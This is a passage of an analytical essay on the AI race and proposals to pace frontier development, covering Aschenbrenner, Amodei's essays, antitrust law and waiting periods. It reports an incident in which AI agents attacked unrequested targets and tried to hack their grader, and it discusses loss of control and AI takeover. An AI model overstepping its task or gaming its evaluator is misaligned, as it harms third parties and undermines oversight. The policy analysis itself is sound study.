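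Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's far more modern weapons helped destroy it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that with billions of automated scientists, a lead of one to three years could create a similar gap, and that even a few months could be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

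A dictator with that much power might never lose it. Soldiers and police can turn on a ruler, but robot forces could obey one person perfectly while AI searched the population for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he fears this partly because he doesn't know what the right values are. A permanent dictatorship might not correct its mistakes the way a free society can.

Amodei has long made a similar argument, though his advice has changed. In a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, he called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". By January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September, he called for slower progress but still warned that not building AI could put it "in the hands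 of authoritarian powers".

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much, or how a better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, the United States might not be able to control it either. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, so the disagreement is about how large a lead democracies need.

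Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the stakes, the case for racing depends on how much it would help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of an authoritarian victory from 20% to 5% but raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 15%. Racing is then worthwhile only if an authoritarian victory would be more than a third as bad as the catastrophe.

People have disagreed since the first nuclear weapons about whether losing to a rival is worse than risking human extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere and ending humanity. Rendall and colleagues cite the opposite view, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They also cite a warning that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control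 of AI.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner agrees that haste is dangerous. He thinks the risks are greatest in a tight race, and that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. If the United States had a two-year lead, it could use part of that time for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research.

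It would then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. The model is the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which America offered help with peaceful nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty before that point "fanciful" because a country that cheated might gain a decisive lead within months. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating.

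The plan works only if racing lengthens the lead, and it may not if the rival races too. A lead in months is the gap in capability divided by the speed of progress. If America is 12 months ahead and both countries double their speed, China needs only six months to reach the level America has now. America's lead in capability is unchanged, but it has half as long to spend on safety.

Some of Aschenbrenner's own proposals would protect the American lead without speeding up development. He wrote in 2024 that China could easily steal American algorithms, and that these might soon be worth as much as ten or even a hundred times more computing power. Better security would protect that advantage however fast the laboratories worked. Restricting chip sales could also slow China without speeding up America, and Amodei now calls for both such restrictions and a slower pace at home. Trying to slow a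 competitor is half of racing as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, but that half leaves more time for caution.

The leader would also have to use its lead as planned. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment. OpenAI's record isn't encouraging either. The company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to align superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke this promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024. A government that believed its survival was at stake would find it even harder to give up six months.

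### Three dangers for the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be as decisive as racers believe, a state that tries to build it first risks war, loss of control and concentrated power.

If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China or Russia would have a strong reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that America would not retaliate with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might escape this danger:

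- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no reason to race them.
- It might hide the project, but its use of electricity, its supply chains and the activity of its researchers would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might expect to win, but they would expect that only in a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

Better security makes it harder for rivals to keep up by stealing the research, but it also gives them more reason to attack.

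The second danger is that the winner loses control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that if the AI would give a decisive advantage, as assumed, losing control is both more likely and more harmful. An AI that outclassed every other advanced AI would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it.

Even if people kept control of the AI, the company, project leader or officials in charge of it could seize power at home much more easily than before. A racing government would probably build the AI quickly and in secret, without the public oversight that might prevent a takeover. Aschenbrenner's obedient robot soldiers would be dangerous under American leaders as well as Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

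War is probably the easiest of these dangers to doubt. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power to stop apparently harmless research, especially if its leaders think superintelligence is science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes.

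The argument is strongest against people who are nearly certain that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. If two rival leaders both put the chance at 20%, one may think that justifies racing, while the other may not think it justifies bombing a nuclear power. Evidence against a decisive advantage makes war less likely, but it also reduces the expected gain from racing.

### The race to the top

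AI companies often argue that if a careful developer holds back, less careful ones will take over the frontier. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a more ambitious version of this argument, in which a careful company competes successfully and so pulls its rivals towards its practices. He says this can happen through recruitment, safety techniques that rivals can adopt, pressure from customers, and published analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they happen without anyone directing them.

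Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But the strategy works best for the company in front, and he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. The company is preparing to go public and puts its potential market at $30 trillion. Karpf therefore questions whether the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei's strategy needs commercial success, but that success also gives rivals a reason to hurry and Anthropic more to lose by slowing down.

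Whether a careful company makes AI safer by competing depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company would build AGI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful company would run a 10% risk and, if it competes, has an even chance of finishing first.

| Effect on the careless company | Its risk of catastrophe | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the newcomer | 20% | 15% |
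| It copies the newcomer's precautions | 12% | 11% |
| It hurries to stay ahead | 30% | 20% |

In the last row, the careful company has made nothing safer. If the same pressure also led it to take less care, it would make things worse.

Rivals can also copy lower standards. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if others do. In 2023, companies sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Brundage thinks the change is due partly to better testing methods and partly to competition.

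Fear of careless rivals is a good reason for a careful company to stay near the frontier, where it can influence others and study the latest models. It is a weaker reason to try to build AGI first, unless the company expects the first AGI to determine everything that follows.

### Would a pause only postpone the danger?

Some people oppose a pause because they think progress would jump when it ended. Developers who stopped training larger models could still buy chips and improve their algorithms. Afterwards someone could use both in one enormous training run, and society would face the change all at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this argument. They point out that if threats against data centres halted AI, hardware and algorithms would keep improving until developers could pass the old frontier without large data centres.

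The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. During a one-year halt in training, developers' stocks of chips could still grow 2.5-fold, in line with recent sales, and better algorithms could double what those chips achieve. The last column of the table shows how far AI would remain behind where it would have been without the pause, if tenfold growth resumed after the jump.

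| What continues during the halt | Jump when training resumes | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips and improving algorithms | 5 times | 3.6 months |
| Only buying chips | 2.5 times | 7.2 months |
| Only improving algorithms | 2 times | 8.4 months |
| Neither | None | 12 months |

This is a good argument against a pause that stops only training and ends suddenly. But it doesn't support racing, because racers would reach the same level even sooner. Developers could avoid the jump by returning to full speed gradually or, instead of stopping, by limiting how much each new model may exceed the last. Unused chips would still make such a limit fragile, since the longer it lasted, the further ahead a developer could get by breaking it.

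Some opponents of slowing down also argue that safety researchers need frontier models, so slowing AI development would slow their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this view: findings about weak models may not apply to stronger ones, and advanced AI could do much of the safety research itself. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one.

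But a slower pace also gives researchers more time with each generation of models. If AI can do safety research, the best time to slow down is when it is good enough to help but still weak enough to control. A developer in a close race would have trouble slowing down then.

### Lives lost to delay

Amodei has a personal reason to worry about delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AGI would save lives, some people will die if it arrives later who could have lived.

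A rough calculation shows when delaying AGI would save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8 billion. Suppose, very optimistically, that AGI would immediately prevent every death. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of the population, so it would save lives overall if it lowered the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough. These figures count only people alive today, and counting future generations would justify much longer delays.

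The answer depends heavily on how dangerous AGI is. Under the optimistic assumption, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could accept a delay of at most 16 months to remove all of it, while someone who puts it at 20% could accept more than 26 years. In practice, delay would probably remove only part of the risk, and the first year would help more than the tenth.

The number of lives saved depends on when AGI arrives and how safe it is, not on who builds it. A person who cared only about saving lives would be glad to give a competitor their best ideas. So the lives lost to delay are a reason to build AGI soon, but not to race a competitor to build it first.

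### Could speed make war less likely?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps offers another argument for speed that doesn't depend on who wins. In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, she argues that the years before AGI may be more dangerous than its arrival. Governments can't tell how capable their rivals' AI is or what those rivals plan to do with it, so they assume the worst. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI faster would leave less time for such mistakes. AGI might then help governments avoid war, for example by predicting how an adversary would interpret a blockade.

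A shorter period is safer only if speed doesn't make each year much more dangerous. If the risk of war is 2% a year, the total risk is 33% over 20 years and 18% over ten. But if faster development raises the risk to 4% a year, the total over ten years is about the same as over 20 years at 2%.

Kreps wants development to be transparent as well as fast, with governments able to see signs of one another's progress, such as test results and computing power used. She acknowledges that a country which reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may be at a disadvantage. A race makes this problem worse because it encourages secrecy. The collection's editors therefore see how competition affects transparency as one of the main questions in choosing between Kreps's view and Brundage's view that speed itself is dangerous.

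Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up could have removed decades of uncertainty. If Hassabis is right that AGI is now two to three years away, speeding up could shorten the wait by three years at most. And because people disagree about what counts as AGI, its arrival may not end the uncertainty.

### How the rival responds

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that one country's racing can push another to race, partly by convincing it that mutual restraint is impossible. Yet people who recommend racing often treat the rival's decision as fixed. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism of Aschenbrenner's essays.

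Even a small influence on the rival's decision can change the best choice. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of catastrophe, suppose the rival is 60% likely to race whatever the other side does. Racing is then slightly better than holding back, with an expected payoff of −14.8 instead of −15.6. But if the rival is 65% likely to race against a racer and 55% likely to race against a country that holds back, holding back is better, with an expected payoff of −14.3 instead of −15.2.

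A rival that sees little danger in AGI may treat another country's restraint as a chance to win. Setting an example therefore works best with a rival that also fears losing control. The rival also has to know about the restraint to respond to it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider that certainty unrealistic, but some American hawks are nearly certain that China will race, so the question matters. In the same example, a country whose rival is certain to race should race too if that adds no danger. If racing would raise the risk of catastrophe from 20% to more than about 29%, it should stay out, even though its rival would then probably win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would make racing harder to justify.

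A country can also try to stop a racing rival. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any project to build superintelligence, preferably through covert action or cyberattacks, with missiles as a last resort. Unlike a race, this would slow both sides. But it would work only if every important government believed the threat, and a mistake about what was happening in a data centre could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to work only for a time, because AI would eventually need less computing power, leaving less to target. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

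### Preparing to ride it out

A country might also prepare to survive a rival's AGI. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States. America would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow AI down. The aim is to discourage attacks and keep as many of America's options open as possible.

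Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so neither superpower could expect to disarm the other, and each had less reason to shoot first in a crisis. Similarly, a country that could withstand attacks by more advanced AI would have less reason to panic if it fell behind.

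Preparation of this kind can also help a country compete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes part of the competition as a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country with the best model that suffers repeated disasters could end up behind one that adopts AI more slowly and recovers quickly from failures.

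Resilience also makes restraint easier, because a country with less to fear from losing the race can hold back with less trust in its rival. A government can also prepare without a treaty and without knowing whether its rival is racing. But if a few months' lead could overwhelm any defence, preparation wouldn't save the loser. Even good defences against a rival's weapons might fail against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

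## Can competing companies slow down together?

Competing AI companies can slow down together, but in early December 2026 nothing required them to. Several of their leaders had called for a slower pace, and Anthropic had delayed some of its own work. American competition law makes a private agreement between rivals to slow down legally risky. Congress could exempt the companies from that law or, more simply, order all of them to wait.

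### What one company can change

A company that slows down alone delays dangerous AI only until the next company builds it. As a hypothetical example, suppose three American developers would reach a dangerous level of capability after 24, 26 and 29 months, and a Chinese developer after 33.

| Who slows down | Length of their delay | When somebody first reaches the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 24 months |
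| The leader | 6 months | 26 months |
| The leading two | 6 months | 29 months |
| All three American developers | 6 months | 30 months |
| All three American developers | 12 months | 33 months |

If the leading company pauses for six months alone, it loses first place and delays AGI by two months. If the other two American companies also pause, AGI is delayed by the full six months and the three keep their order. They can't delay AGI beyond the point when the first developer outside the agreement would build it.

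In a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. American companies acting together could therefore probably slow down by at most about a year before losing their lead, unless Chinese progress slowed too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that it would slow, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

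The table also assumes that each company's speed has no effect on the others. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race. If so, a leader that slowed down might take some pressure off its rivals and gain more than two months. But slowing down might also tempt a rival to overtake the leader.

Companies that slow down together also need a way to check on one another. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down."

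### From a letter to an accord

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out in July and eventually had 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make it possible to "buy time" later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter does not commit the signatories or their employers to anything.

In August OpenAI announced that new safeguards would guide how fast it developed its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy.

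The Hugging Face incident also helped change Amodei's mind. As he described it in September, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

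1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down. Amodei considers that step the key to verifying any later promise about pace.

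Support came quickly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. Neither promised to do anything in these statements, though OpenAI had delayed Astra's launch the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet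 regularly to set safety standards.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor might catch a company breaking its own safety rules, but a company could pass every audit without slowing down.

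### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, and a good motive is rarely a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that only Congress could make exceptions. Courts could give the same answer to AI companies that agreed to improve their products more slowly.

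About a week after Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged victims are people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

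To win, the consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Companies can legally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. Each can also legally decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes the others will follow. So Anthropic can announce a delay and OpenAI can match it without either breaking the law. But since neither has promised the other anything, either can speed up again at any time.

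The government could make a real agreement legal in several ways. Congress could pass an exemption from antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, though customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protect the participants from antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used the act in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

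AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also oppose an exemption, calling it a ruse, and suggest a structure for safety talks instead. The companies may not need an exemption for much of what they want to do. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

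Under antitrust law, joint safety work is easier to defend than an agreement to slow development. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour benefits customers, whereas agreeing to slow down deliberately holds back the product. The safest way to impose a limit is for Congress to require it. Companies that slow down because the law requires it have not made a deal with their rivals, so they need no antitrust exemption. They also have less reason to fear that their rivals will cheat.

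### What Amodei asked for in November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines such a law and lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could extend this period substantially.

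Amodei also said that Anthropic, without a law requiring it, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) also covered the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

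As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. It will continue its pause on releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. More than 100 employees, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards.

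| Step in 2026 | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing |
| Amodei's three-step plan, September | Anthropic has promised to let in embedded evaluators |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies have promised controls and audits, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise |
| Amodei's outline for a law, November | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
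| Anthropic's delays, November | Anthropic has promised to wait, but it can change its mind |

The staff transfer may matter more than the delay, because it shifts the balance between safety and capability work and can last for years.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gives up by delaying training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a public promise were fake. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see how it used its chips and publish what they found.

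### How much time would waiting buy?

Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days, and work on the next generation stops until the newest model is allowed to help with it. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days and cuts the pace by 33%. A 90-day wait lengthens it to 210 days and cuts the pace by 43%.

But researchers would keep working during the wait with the previous model, which they are already allowed to use. Suppose it makes them 80% as productive as the new one would. In a 60-day wait they would do 48 of the 120 days' worth of work needed, leaving 72, so the cycle would take 132 days instead of the 180 it would take if they stopped.

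| Length of the wait | Cut in pace if research stops | Cut in pace if research continues at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 9% |
| 90 days | 43% | 13% |

If the previous model made researchers only half as productive as the new one would, a 60-day wait would cut the pace by 20%. Waiting therefore slows a company most when each model is much better than the last. This is useful in a brake on recursive self-improvement, and it fits Amodei's description of the waiting period as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

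The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, estimated the effect with a much more detailed model. If a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027, the median delay would be about two months for AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These figures assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Under Amodei's wording, it would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

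Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to look as far ahead as superintelligence. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Each delay is longer than a single wait because the effect builds up over several generations of AI models. The delays are still fairly short because research continues with an AI model that is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock point out that these waits would not gain the year or two Amodei hoped for.

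Anthropic's six-week training delay gains even less time. Lifland reports a median gain of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic has put off one training run, but its researchers are still looking for better methods, and the run can use whatever they have found when it starts in January. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If that help would have made research 6% faster, a number chosen for illustration, the loss is 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

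Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because rivals are so close. Both assessments can be right. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic could lose a lot of business from a delay that hardly changes when anyone reaches a dangerous level of AI. If Anthropic uses the time to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if no one reaches that level any later.

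### Who gains from a slower pace?

Karpf objects less to pacing than to letting Amodei design it. He thinks all of Amodei's September proposals suit Anthropic, which is leading the commercial race, and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would strongly appeal to the company in the lead.

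Karpf is also sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government forces them to. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, somebody with a stake in Anthropic will probably be paying them. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

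The November outline would partly address this by making evaluators compulsory and giving the government power to act on their findings, but it does not settle who pays the evaluators. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for example by making them too expensive for newcomers to follow. Doescher (2026) had made a similar argument in October in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*. She argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

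This criticism fits some proposals better than others. A broad antitrust exemption would let the leading companies decide in private how fast to improve their products, without any say from newcomers. A waiting period set by law would most restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says complying with federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

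### Too little pacing

Other critics want a much greater slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei proposed slowing to about 50, but the only safe choice was to stop. After the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Anthropic's models come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point of greatest danger. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by only 12 weeks, even if all work stopped during each one.

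Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. He still considers the waiting period promising and sees some value in Anthropic practising a 14-day version.

His colleagues have suggested a domestic limit that researchers could not evade by using an older model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. The government or the companies would then cap the share used to make AI more capable. In one illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

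Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, several times as long as the waiting period would. They think even that probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put something more durable in place. A cap also has a commercial advantage over a pause, because companies can earn money with the chips they take away from research. But companies would have an incentive to relabel their research. Training a model on its conversations with customers, for instance, both serves customers and improves the next model.

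Amodei would instead block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. That approach lets careful companies go ahead, but someone has to judge whether the improvements are good enough, which is much harder to do confidently than auditing a chip count. Lifland expects people to dispute these judgements because current measurements of the risks are so poor.

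### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety, so it promised a step more drastic than pacing. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

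If OpenAI kept this promise, it would help in the situation that theory suggests is most dangerous, a close contest between the best two teams. The leader would lose its nearest rival and gain that rival's researchers and computers, so it could take more care. No other company would have to agree beforehand, although antitrust regulators might well object to two of the largest AI developers joining forces.

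The promise applies only if OpenAI itself concludes that a competitor is both ahead and trustworthy. That was easier to imagine in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit without shareholders, than it is now that investors have put in many billions of dollars. The promise could also be triggered soon. If Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away, then by the end of 2027, if not sooner, some project could have a better-than-even chance of building it within the following two years.

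The clause may still have formal standing, but OpenAI was not acting on it in late 2026. It was selling Astra in competition with Anthropic and Google, and the steps it had taken to slow down applied to its own models. A stronger version of the promise would let an outside body decide when the condition had been met and would commit several companies, so each would know in advance which of them was supposed to stop.

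## Could states build AGI jointly, or agree to build it slowly?

States could do either if each could check what the others were doing with their AI chips. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions, but not to limit how fast either develops AI. A joint project would end the race among its members, though it might intensify their rivalry with whoever stayed out. A limit on speed would be easiest to enforce now, while the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, and would become harder to enforce each year as training gets cheaper.

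### Who would own it?

A government could end the rivalry between its own companies by merging their AGI projects into one. In the United States, the merged project would pool the companies' chips and researchers, and the president and a few officials would decide how to use the resulting AI. Katzke and Futerman's warning that the people in charge could seize power at home applies most directly to this design, because no other American developer would have comparable AI.

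CERN, the model Demis Hassabis prefers, divides control among many countries. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. Openness suits particle physics because its discoveries can't be used as weapons. A joint AGI laboratory that published everything would give its work to countries that had refused to join and weren't bound by its rules, so it would have to share control as CERN does but restrict what it published.

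In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, suggest another model. A group of countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global communications satellite network. MacAskill and Hadshar chose it because AGI, like satellite communication, would have mainly commercial uses. Members invested money, earned a return and voted in proportion to their shares. The United States began with 61%, enough to block any decision. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes.

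Through Intelsat, America gained partners' money and markets without giving up its lead, and its allies owned part of a system they would otherwise have had to rent. A similar AGI project might appeal to countries that can't compete alone. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded the rival Intersputnik in 1971. Intelsat's members had also promised not to launch competing systems that would do it serious economic harm, yet in 1984 President Reagan decided that private competitors were in America's national interest. A country that left an AGI project could do more damage, because it might take a copy of the model with it.

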